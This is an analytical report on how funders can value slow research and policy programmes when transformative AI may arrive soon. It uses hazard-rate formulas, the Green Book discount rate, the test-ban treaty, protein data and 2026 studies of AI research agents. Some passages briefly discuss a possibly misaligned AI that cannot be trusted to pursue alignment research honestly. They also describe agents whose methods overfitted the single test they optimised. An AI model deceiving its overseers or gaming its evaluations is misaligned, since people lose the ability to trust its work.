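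Some fields also become useful in less than twenty years. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found AI governance, a field Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their help. The applicants may not be so lucky, but a funder can ask them what would have to happen for their field to be useful in ten years. At a 5% annual hazard, that would raise its chance of finishing first from 36% to 60%.

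### Steps that AI can and cannot shorten

AI may also shorten the programme before making it obsolete. How much time it saves depends on how much of the programme is work rather than waiting.

Suppose the twenty-year programme consists of twelve years of reading, programming, analysis and writing, done one after another, and eight years of following animals through successive breeding seasons. If AI makes the first kind of work twice as fast, the programme takes fourteen years, and S rises from 36% to 49% at a 5% annual hazard. If AI does that work instantly, the fieldwork still takes eight years, so S cannot rise above 66% at the same hazard.

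A project that depends on children growing up gains much less. If the laboratory work takes five years and the children then need twenty to grow up and contribute, S(25) is 28%. Making the laboratory work ten times faster saves four and a half years and raises the chance of finishing first to 35%, but it doesn't shorten the twenty years the children need. A twenty-year follow-up study of dementia has the same problem, although AI might eventually find an early sign of the disease that lets researchers end the study sooner.

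The planner also has to identify which steps delay the others. If researchers analyse each year's blood samples while they wait for the next year's, faster analysis will not make the project finish sooner, though it may make the work cheaper or better.

Legislation and official policy lie in between. In December 2025 the British Treasury appointed two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review the rate it uses to compare present and future benefits. They spent about six months reading the research, recalculating the models, running a survey and meeting panels of experts, and reported on 30 June 2026. The Treasury published its answer on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). AI could probably have done much of the reading and modelling in days, but the experts would still have had to meet and ministers would still have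 had to decide. Unlike the length of a childhood, these waits are set by custom, and a government in a hurry can shorten them.

Assuming that AI speeds up research equally in the fast and slow cases can overstate S, because AI will probably help research most in the fast case, where the programme has the least time. With the equally likely hazards of 20% and 2% used earlier, suppose that AI halves the programme to ten years in the fast case but does not shorten it in the slow one. S then rises from 34% to 39%. A planner who assumed ten years in both cases would get 46%.

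### The Treasury's allowance for catastrophe

The British government already makes a small allowance for the possibility that a disaster will prevent a project's benefits. This allowance is part of the discount rate in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging public spending. The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance published in February, sets a rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years and shows how it is made up:

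3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%)

The 0.5% reflects society's impatience. The last term accounts for people getting richer, by an assumed 2% a year, which makes an extra pound matter less to them. The 1.0% in the middle, which the guidance calls L, covers catastrophic risk. The Treasury defines this as an allowance for "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal", giving the example of natural disasters unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium because projects tend to bring larger benefits when people are already better off.

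*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) says the February guidance assumes L covers existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities", though the guidance's definition of L does not mention obsolescence. Freeman and Groom want to move obsolescence from the discount rate to the estimate of each project's benefits. They would keep L at 1%, but only as an adjustment for benefits that rise and fall with the economy.

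Even if the whole 1% were the hazard of TAI, a twenty-year programme would keep 82% of its value, compared with 36% at the 5% hazard used above and 12% at the 10% hazard. The official figure does not come from a forecast of AI, so it is not evidence against the higher hazards. The review considers growth in consumption per person of 1% to 1.75% a year, which is roughly ordinary growth continuing. If TAI doubled the pace of technological progress, growth would probably leave that range. Freeman and Groom recommend reviewing the rate early if growth forecasts change substantially.

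The Treasury treats uncertainty much as the example of fast and slow futures does. Its February guidance lowers the discount rate to 3% after thirty years and 2.5% after 75, because the numbers behind it are uncertain. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs did not justify a large decline in the rate. The case for a large decline rests on uncertainty about whether the country will spend the next century in a period of high or low growth. This uncertainty, like the AI planner's, is about which world one is in, so it does not average out from year to year.

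The government has since cut the main rate to 3%, as the review recommended. Freeman's university reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part (University of York, 2026). The cut raises the weight on a benefit in 2046 from about 50% to 55%. That gain is small compared with the effect of a 5% hazard, which removes almost two-thirds of the twenty-year programme's value.

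A funder can account for obsolescence when estimating benefits, as the review advises, whatever the official guidance requires. The expected benefit in 2046 is then S(20) × V, which the funder discounts to today's value. With a 5% annual hazard and the 3% discount rate, the programme's 100 units are worth about 20 today, while the two-year project's 50 units are worth about 42. Together, the hazard and discount rate are equivalent to a single discount rate of 8.4% a year.

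Some funders should apply less than the full 3%. Much of that rate is based on the expectation that people will be richer, which has little to do with the welfare of a wild bird. A funder who cares equally about benefits in 2028 and 2046 can leave out the discount rate but still has to multiply by S(20), because the hazard affects whether the benefits arrive at all.

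## What an unfinished project yields

The formula S(20) × V gives a programme no credit for anything it does in its first nineteen years. That is right for a bridge, which nobody can cross until the last span is in place, but most research and policy programmes do some good earlier. A planner can allow for this by estimating the value the programme delivers in each year, v(t), multiplying it by the chance that TAI has not arrived by then, and adding up the years:

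Expected value = v(1) × S(1) + v(2) × S(2) + … + v(20) × S(20)

Suppose the programme is worth 100 units and delivers 5 of them every year. At a 5% annual hazard, the first year's 5 units have an expected value of 4.75, the tenth year's about 3, and the twentieth year's 1.8, for a total of about 61. If the programme delivered all 100 units at the end instead, the expected value would be 36. At a 10% hazard, the expected value is 40 with yearly delivery and 12 with delivery at the end.

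This can reverse the funder's choice. In the example that opened this report, the two-year project had an expected value of 45 and the long programme 36. If the programme's value comes evenly over its twenty years, its expected value rises to 61. It matches the two-year project even if only 37 of its 100 units come evenly and the other 63 come at the end.

### The mistake of planning to a median date

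Holly Elmore's *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) makes this argument without the formula. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. She has seen people give up viable projects because the best results might not come until 2029. They then spend months looking for something faster and usually find something worse. She thinks they assume a project must finish by the median date of their forecast "or else it won't count". She wants them to count what the project does before that date, as well as the futures in which AI arrives later.

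For example, suppose a four-year campaign would deliver 10 units in its first year, then 20, 30 and 40, and the organiser thinks there is a 50% chance that TAI arrives within two years. At a constant hazard, the expected value is about 38 units. Someone who insists on finishing before the median date would value the campaign at zero, while someone who counts only the first two years, at full value, would get 30. More than half of the 38 units come from the last two years, because the campaign delivers more per year by then and still has a fair chance of doing so before TAI arrives.

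Elmore says in the comments that she had PauseAI in mind. Some of its supporters thought protests and local groups would take too long to build, and wanted to try to go viral on social media. She replied that protests have some effect while they are still small, partly because they attract attention on social media. She has also met people who think short timelines rule out a doctorate, which assumes that a student can do nothing useful before graduating. As a student at Harvard, she had flexible hours and a campus full of people to organise.

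Elmore has an obvious interest in keeping people in a movement that grows slowly, and she gives no figures for how many projects people have abandoned or how well their replacements did. She also claims in her title that "we already know what we need to know" about timelines, which does not follow from her argument about adding up the years. One commenter, tlevin, agreed that people plan too much around a single year, but pointed out that the case for graduate school still depends on how soon the most important decisions about AI will come. The formula supports tlevin's point, because S(t) appears in every term. At a 5% hazard, the programme that yields value evenly beats the two-year project by 61 to 45, but at 10% the two are almost level, at 40 and 41.

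### Payoff profiles

A single programme usually produces several kinds of result, which deliver their value differently over time. Trained people, data and methods can come early. A new field or political movement compounds, because the people who join it bring in others. A treaty ban that a fixed list of countries must ratify has a threshold, because it lacks full legal force until the last of them ratifies it.

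The table compares four programmes, each worth 100 units if it runs for twenty years. The last column uses the example from the previous section, in which the annual hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 20%.

| Payoff profile | Delivered after 10 years | Expected value, 5% hazard | Expected value, 10% hazard | Expected value, 2% or 20% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 20 units a year for five years | 100 | 86 | 74 | 74 |
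| Even: 5 units a year | 50 | 61 | 40 | 51 |
| Compounding: grows 20% a year | 14 | 46 | 22 | 40 |
| Threshold: everything in year 20 | 0 | 36 | 12 | 34 |

A compounding programme loses more when cut short than one that delivers value evenly, because most of its value comes late. In this example, it delivers about half a unit in the first year and 17 in the last. The average unit arrives after 15.5 years, compared with 10.5 for the even programme. If TAI arrives after ten years, the even programme has delivered half of its value and the compounding programme only a seventh.

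Giving What We Can, one of the examples in Ord's Forethought essay, has grown from two founders to 10,000 or more members. If it had grown at a constant percentage rate, it would have had only about 140 members halfway through that period. The real path was surely less smooth, but any such organisation that is interrupted in its early years misses out on most of its eventual members. Those 140 members' donations would still have helped someone, though, because a charity can spend a donation soon after receiving it.

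Ord's other example, AI governance, would probably have produced less of value if the work had stopped early, because much of that value comes from advice that governments have only recently begun to seek.

The table gives all four programmes the same total value, so it doesn't show the main attraction of compounding. Suppose two projects each deliver 1 unit in their first year. One stays at 1 unit a year and the other grows by 20% a year. Over twenty years the steady project delivers 20 units and the growing one 187. At a 5% hazard, their expected values are 12 and 86, so the growing project is still worth about seven times as much, although it loses a larger share of its value. At a 10% hazard it is still worth about five times as much.

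That comparison overstates the growing project's value, because people who spend time recruiting have less time for the work itself. If the growing project began at a tenth of the steady project's output, its expected value at a 5% hazard would be under 9 units, less than the steady project's. A funder therefore needs to know how much a movement achieves while it is small, as well as how fast it grows.

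In a reply to Elmore, Benjamin Todd estimated that people could get roughly ten times more leverage by investing in their own skills, an organisation or a movement, and he thought this could easily make up for the chance of being too late. If the tenfold gain is real, he is probably right about plans that pay off in the 2030s. Even at a 10% hazard, ten is well above the break-even multiple for a ten-year project, though it is not far above the 8.2 needed for a twenty-year project. Todd did not say how he arrived at ten, and in the same comment he thought that building the effective altruism movement in general had become less attractive than direct work on AI.

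### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, has still not entered into force thirty years after its adoption. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 2026), and 71 states signed it on the day it opened for signature two weeks later. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the Vienna body preparing for the treaty to take effect, it will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it.

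After Tonga joined in July 2026, the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia cited the American failure to ratify the treaty, which the US Senate had rejected by 51 votes to 48 in 1999.

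A planner in 1996 who counted value only from the day the treaty took effect would therefore assign no value to the thirty years since, and would leave out the monitoring network. The treaty requires a working verification system on the day it enters into force, so its staff started building one in 1997 without waiting for the ratifications. By July 2026 they had certified 307 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

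The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, including the first, in October 2006, when only about 60% of the network was operating. After that test, a station 7,500 kilometres away in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. In 2013, member states received data on the third test before North Korea announced it.

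The results also improved as the network grew. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Nuclear Test* reports that 22 stations detected the 2006 test, 61 detected the 2009 test and 96 detected the 2013 test. According to the Arms Control Association, the area within which the network could locate an explosion shrank by nearly 700 square kilometres between 2006 and 2013, to 181 square kilometres. Part of a project that looks like a pure threshold on paper has therefore been useful for about twenty years, and has become more useful over time.

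It is harder to say how much of the decline in nuclear testing the treaty caused. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests before it opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea, according to Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). But by the time it opened, the Cold War had ended and the United States had already stopped testing, in 1992. The organisation that oversees the treaty credits it with helping to create a strong norm against testing, which is plausible, though the organisation is not neutral. The norm is under strain because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

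The missing ratifications are also a real drawback. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, as saying that nobody could confidently establish their cause from those data alone. The network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were much smaller.

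The treaty allows inspections to resolve such a dispute, but only after it enters into force. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Floyd told the Russian journalist Elena Chernenko that about 250 experts from more than sixty countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in 2026. The skills and equipment exist, but no government can yet request an inspection under the treaty, so nearly all the value of that work still depends on the nine ratifications.

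The monitoring has survived political setbacks that the legal process did not. Russia finished the last of its 32 stations a month after revoking its ratification, and Floyd says it continues to send the data to Vienna. But the network needs constant upkeep. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, and the CTBTO warns that it cannot keep running equipment that has outlived its useful life. If governments stopped paying, stations would soon stop being useful and the network would gradually fail, whereas a trained researcher keeps her skills when a grant ends. A planner who includes the network's kind of value in v(t) therefore also has to include the cost of maintaining it.

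One treaty is not enough to show how often unfinished programmes yield this much, and governments paid for this one's instruments. It also stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. The governments that use its data still exist, whereas TAI might change or remove the people who would have used a project's results. But the case shows that a planner can be badly wrong to treat a programme as worthless until it meets its formal goal.

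### When early results are worth little

An applicant who knows that funders worry about AI has a reason to promise early results. Almost any programme can list some, such as a workshop in the second year, a research agenda in the third and a journal in the fifth. These milestones can help a funder check whether the work is on schedule, and the funder may want the right to stop if it is not. But v(t) should include only the good that the programme does, and holding a workshop does not by itself benefit anyone outside the programme.

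Such milestones can lower the programme's value, because they take time. Suppose the applicants spend a fifth of their effort on interim products, so the main findings come after twenty-five years instead of twenty. At a 5% hazard, the expected value of the final 100 units falls from 36 to 28. If the interim products deliver their value evenly over the twenty-five years, they must be worth about 15 units in total to make up the loss.

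Some early results are real achievements but do no good in time, because nobody uses them before the programme ends. A careful survey of bird populations may be excellent science, but if its only readers are colleagues who need it for a study that finishes in 2046, its value should be counted in 2046. The same applies to training. If a programme trains a dozen researchers by its sixth year and they all go on to work towards the final findings, counting the researchers in year six and the findings in year twenty counts the same value twice.

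The planner can guard against this by naming the user of each interim result and entering the result's value in the year it will be used. "Policymakers" is too vague. The planner should be able to say which agency or company would use the result, which decision it would change, and what that organization would do without it. It is best to ask the organization directly, since applicants tend to overestimate demand for their work.

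For a programme on the welfare of wild animals, part of the list might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Interim result | Named user | Where its value belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A way to measure stress in wild birds, year 6 | An airport choosing in year 7 between two methods of keeping birds off the runway | Year 7 |
| Three trained researchers, year 6 | A wildlife agency that has agreed to hire them | From year 7, spread over their years at the agency |
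| Nine trained researchers, year 6 | The programme's own laboratories | Year 20, as part of the final findings |
| An annual conference | Nobody outside the field | Year 20, if it makes the findings better or quicker |

The monitoring network passes this test fairly well. National data centres analyse its signals for their governments, and the data also help with earthquake monitoring and tsunami warnings. The estimate of its value should be somewhat lower, though, because some of the information would be available without it. North Korea announced its tests anyway, and a large power can watch for explosions with its own instruments. The network probably adds most for smaller countries, which would otherwise have to take a large power's word for what had happened.

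Checking who will use the interim results can change the funder's decision. Suppose the applicants say that the programme will produce half of its 100 units evenly over the twenty years and half at the end. At a 5% hazard, the expected value is 48, slightly better than the two-year project's 45. The funder then asks who will use each interim result, and the applicants can name users for only 20 of the 50 early units. The other 30 are steps towards the final findings, so the funder counts them in year twenty instead. This lowers the programme's expected value to 41, making the two-year project the better choice.

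The applicants may be able to respond by reordering the work, much as the treaty's staff built the monitoring stations before the ban took effect. If they can find a part of the final findings worth 20 units that an agency would use without the rest, and finish it in year seven, the expected value rises back to about 48.

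## What stays useful after capable AI arrives

So far the formula has given no value to work that is unfinished when TAI arrives. This undervalues the work if AI systems can take it over and complete it. Such a hand-off could give a programme some value even in futures where TAI arrives before it is finished.

Unfinished work does not have to be worth much to affect the funder's choice. At a 5% annual hazard, TAI interrupts the twenty-year programme in about 64 of 100 possible futures, on average after about eight years of work. If the programme delivers everything at the end, its expected value is 36 units, compared with 45 for the two-year project. The two are equal if the programme's unfinished work is worth an average of about 15 units in the interrupted futures. If nobody uses that work in half of those futures, because of a catastrophe or a lack of interest, it has to be worth an average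 of about 29 units in the other half.

### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues for the hand-off in only three paragraphs, with agent foundations as its main example. Agent foundations is the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. Researchers ask, for instance, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or when it can trust a more intelligent successor to keep its aims. Good answers might help people build a powerful AI that keeps pursuing the goals its makers intended.

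Nesov grants that some research of this kind has no hope of becoming practical for decades if humans do all the work. But on short timelines, AI systems that can do research will arrive much sooner, and people will have to choose what those systems work on from the directions that somebody has already described. The better people understand a direction, the better they can choose and then direct the AI. Any understanding that researchers gain beforehand therefore improves the instructions, even if their agenda is still "hopelessly incomplete". Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement.

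Most of the long programme's expected value has so far come from futures where TAI arrives late, but the hand-off adds value if TAI arrives early. Nesov thinks the hand-off matters most for agent foundations. Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and AI control, which tries to stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage, may be useful soon even without the hand-off.

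An AI able to finish the research could presumably also redo the part that people have done. If it could repeat ten years of human work in a week, the hand-off would save only a week. Nesov argues that the AI might otherwise spend that week, and the weeks after it, on something else. This matters a great deal if only a few months separate the automation of AI research from the first system that people cannot control, but much less in the study of wild birds, where losing a few weeks would do little harm.

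Suppose, for example, that six years of work on the safety theory discussed earlier produces proofs of several theorems and a precise definition of what it means for an AI to keep its aims while redesigning itself. A later AI might prove the same theorems in an afternoon. The definition could be far more useful, because people can use it to state what they want and check whether they have got it. But if the definition is subtly wrong, the AI may solve the wrong problem.

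### Who directs the AI

In a reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic said he expected the leaders of AI companies to choose the research agenda or delegate the choice to AI systems. If the leaders did not respect a line of research, their AI workforce would probably never pursue it, and the human work on it would be wasted. He therefore wanted researchers to put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help.

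John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought this gave company leaders too much importance. He argued that no company had been able to keep a large lead for long, and that if even one kept selling access to its best models, outsiders could direct those models themselves. He thought researchers should learn to use AI systems that do research well and worry less about impressing the companies.

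Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would still have most of the computing power. Once AI could automate research, they would use more of that power for their own projects and sell less, so outsiders could not compete. Wentworth doubted that every company would do this or that alignment research would need so much computing power. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought companies might stop selling their best models once these became dangerous or more profitable to use in-house. If progress was also accelerating, a model ninety days behind the best might be much less capable.

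In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model, and they give each side some support. OpenAI chose the problems, as Jurkovic would have expected, and outsiders could not use the model, as Ruthenis had feared. But the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of the company's public ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. An outside theorist could afford this if a company sold the model. OpenAI has also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

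Wentworth's answer is therefore fairly good for theory that needs little computing power, if companies release the relevant models in time, but weaker for research that involves training large models. A planner who depends on a hand-off should know which company or research group would pick up the work, just as they should be able to name a user for each interim result.

### Trust and the tenfold loss

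An AI with access to the agenda also has to pursue it honestly. Kabir Kumar, another commenter, thought Nesov was assuming that an AI capable of such research would have few goals of its own. The commenter Haiku objected that the AI would be misaligned, so nobody could trust its help. This objection is especially serious for alignment research, because people would be relying on a possibly misaligned AI to work out how to align AI.

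People could still use a capable AI's answers if they could reliably check them. Another commenter concluded that, on short timelines, a framework for verifying an approach is one of the most important things to prepare. That favours research with clear standards of success, and agent foundations has few. A proof is easy to check once it is in the right form, but checking that its definitions describe a real AI is much harder.

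Charbel-Raphaël, also replying to Nesov, estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing for a future AI researcher. But he added that the same hours could go into policy or making present models safer, and that a badly mistaken agenda might mislead the AI. He also suspected that researchers liked the argument because it let them continue their existing work.

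He did not say how he arrived at ten. In the funder's example, if unfinished work keeps a tenth of the programme's full value in futures where the programme is interrupted, it adds about 6 units and brings the programme to 42, still below the two-year project's 45. So the hand-off is not negligible even after a tenfold loss, although it doesn't change the decision here.

In 2024, before Nesov wrote, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with agent foundations, announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for long enough to find a realistic way forward. It continued some alignment research, "though much less than before", according to a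 member of its communications team.

MIRI's first reason is the argument against a slow programme, applied to its own work. Nesov could answer that people don't have to finish the research in time if AI can finish it for them, but someone as pessimistic as MIRI would presumably doubt that anyone could trust the AI to do so. The second reason is different, because if MIRI's new work led to an agreement that stopped AI development for decades, slow research would have the time it needs and MIRI's old work would become more valuable.

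### What AI did with human research in 2026

Experiments in 2026 show how much human direction current AI systems need. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here meaning agreement with a user's false belief). Four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Then, for up to 48 hours, five others proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared their scores.

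For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' search overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favors the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and could not test and revise the idea, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

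Thirty runs that began with one of these human ideas did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. At least when success is easy to measure, this is evidence against Nesov's view that human direction adds much.

But every run began with the same survey of human research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 29% with the survey. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on the same earlier approach. People had also designed the tests, and agents that worked towards only one test found methods that did not carry over to others. These years of published methods and tests probably did help, although a suggestion that took someone a day added nothing measurable.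 Chen and colleagues did not test a half-finished theory of the kind Nesov has in mind.

AI did much worse when nobody could give it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data a model receives. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to the web and to chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

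The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings.

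An agenda might have helped with this, because people who had spent years on the question could have told the agents which hypothesis deserved a second attempt and what evidence would settle it. But Kirgis and colleagues deliberately gave no hints about promising directions, so their experiment did not test whether such advice would have worked. It also covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but stronger models have appeared since and might produce a different result.

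Mathematicians have been leaving well-prepared work for others for centuries. An open problem is a very small unfinished research agenda, with an exact question and an agreed standard for an answer. OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and in October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes these groups as principal results together with related arguments and alternative proofs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

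Some of the results also used human methods in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a technique he used in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended in another paper. He was "stunned" that both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he thought could hardly be further apart. His case is good evidence that AI can find uses for human research that its authors didn't expect, though both papers were already finished and published.

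It is less clear how much of the direction came from people. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model had posed them itself. If they are right, AI is beginning to set its own problems too. Infobae also reports that two mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in an earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI denies this. If the accusation is true, the two mathematicians' unfinished research was handed off without their agreement.

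Checking the results took longer than producing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. By 10 October another fourteen proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues say is normal in advanced mathematics. They count complete formal proofs for 42% of the results, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts them for 127 of the 372 problems, or about a third.

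These formal proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. But a proof can pass this check even if the statement it proves is not the one mathematicians care about. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In late October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but withheld its 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them.

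Lean's history is encouraging for slow projects. Work on it began in 2013, and volunteers have spent years translating ordinary mathematics into a shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean is now one of the few practical ways to check hundreds of AI proofs without reading every line, although much of this work once looked like a laborious way to state what mathematicians already knew.

### Protein structures and Cyc

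Some long research programmes kept their value after machine learning overtook them. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades, biologists worked out these shapes one at a time, usually by crystallising proteins and scattering X-rays off the crystals. They placed the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures.

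In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health began the Protein Structure Initiative to determine protein structures faster. The plan was to solve a few examples from each family of proteins and use computers to estimate the rest from their similarities. The programme ran for fifteen years, with budgets totalling nearly $900 million over three phases. By 2010 its laboratories had solved about 5,000 structures. The first two phases cost about $600 million, or roughly $120,000 per structure, including the development of new equipment and methods. Critics complained that many of the chosen proteins were of little interest to biologists.

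Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank and on large databases of protein sequences. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy on most of the proteins in CASP, a blind test that researchers had run every two years since 1994. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published more than 200 million predictions.

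AlphaFold took over much of the work the initiative was built to do, but training it required structures like those the initiative had produced. Reasoning alone could not have produced them, because somebody had to make the proteins and measure them. The initiative's laboratories also provided many of the new structures that CASP used to test earlier prediction methods.

The initiative's contribution to AlphaFold is harder to estimate. Its 5,000 structures were about 3% of the training set, though they covered an unusually wide range of protein families. When Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold as OpenFold, they found that a version trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, did nearly as well early in training. So AlphaFold would probably have worked without this programme, although the archive as a whole was essential. A funder deciding whether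 to add to an existing collection should consider the value of the addition, not of the whole collection.

Cyc was a similarly long attempt to give computers common sense. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in Texas in 1984. He and his colleagues wrote down, in a logical language, facts that people rarely state, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. In 1986 Lenat thought the work would take about 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 history of the project, puts the total at some 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million assertions.

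Language models learned much of the same everyday knowledge from ordinary writing. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on web pages, books and Wikipedia, and did not list Cyc among its sources. People had written this text for other reasons, so it cost AI companies very little to collect. The companies did not need a hand-built version in a special notation.

Cyc was also mostly private. Lenat's company released part of it for free but stopped distributing that version in 2017. Cyc earned money from customers over the years, but it might have found more uses if it had been fully public. Shortly before his death in 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed that language models could learn from Cyc and that its explicit reasoning could help people check what the models wrote. Few developers seem to have taken up the proposal, but it was a sensible view of where Cyc might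 still be valuable, since a system that learned from everybody's writing could still use an independent check.

### What an AI system would still need

These cases suggest judging an unfinished programme by whether it produces data, definitions or checks that an AI system would need and could not quickly make itself. Protein structures met this criterion because they came from slow and expensive measurements. Cyc largely failed to meet it because ordinary text was an adequate substitute. Two cases chosen with hindsight cannot prove the criterion, but it also fits the experiments of 2026, in which AI relied on human tests and methods and gained nothing measurable from a researcher's one-day idea.

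The table applies the test to several products of research. The answers are judgements, and better AI could change them.

| Product | Would an AI system need it? | Could it quickly make its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the same animals over ten breeding seasons | Yes, to study how their welfare changes | No |
| A definition of what it means for an AI to keep its aims | Yes, if the definition is right | Perhaps, but people would struggle to judge it |
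| A trusted library for checking proofs | Yes, to convince people of its results | Partly, but people would have to check the new library |
| A survey of published research | Only briefly | Yes, in hours |
| Hand-written rules of common sense | Rarely | Yes, from ordinary text |

Agent foundations does moderately well on this test. Its theorems are probably easy to replace, but its definitions may be harder to replace because people need some independent understanding to judge the AI's proposals. A group that expects to hand its work to AI should therefore spend more time stating problems clearly and explaining what would count as a solution. It should also record why promising approaches failed, which researchers rarely publish.

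Long-running studies of ageing are more likely to stay useful. Commenting on Nesov's post, avturchin responded to the claim that AI will solve ageing and make human research on it irrelevant. Avturchin argued that much of this research consists of collecting data about very slow processes, and that having more of this data will make it easier for AI to continue the work. An AI may need only minutes to analyse twenty years of blood tests, but it cannot collect past samples that nobody took.

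The Dunedin Study in New Zealand, which has followed about a thousand people born in 1972 and 1973, shows how quick calculations can depend on two decades of measurements. Daniel Belsky and colleagues examined how nineteen measures of the participants' health changed between the ages of 26 and 45. They then used machine learning to find chemical marks on DNA that predicted how quickly each person had aged. The resulting method, published in 2022, estimates a person's pace of ageing from a single blood sample.

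AI might eventually find treatments for ageing without long-running studies, by experimenting on cells or short-lived animals. But to show that a treatment works in people without waiting for them to age, researchers have to rely on early signs of later health. Long-running studies are the main way to find out which signs are reliable, so they help test treatments as well as provide data.

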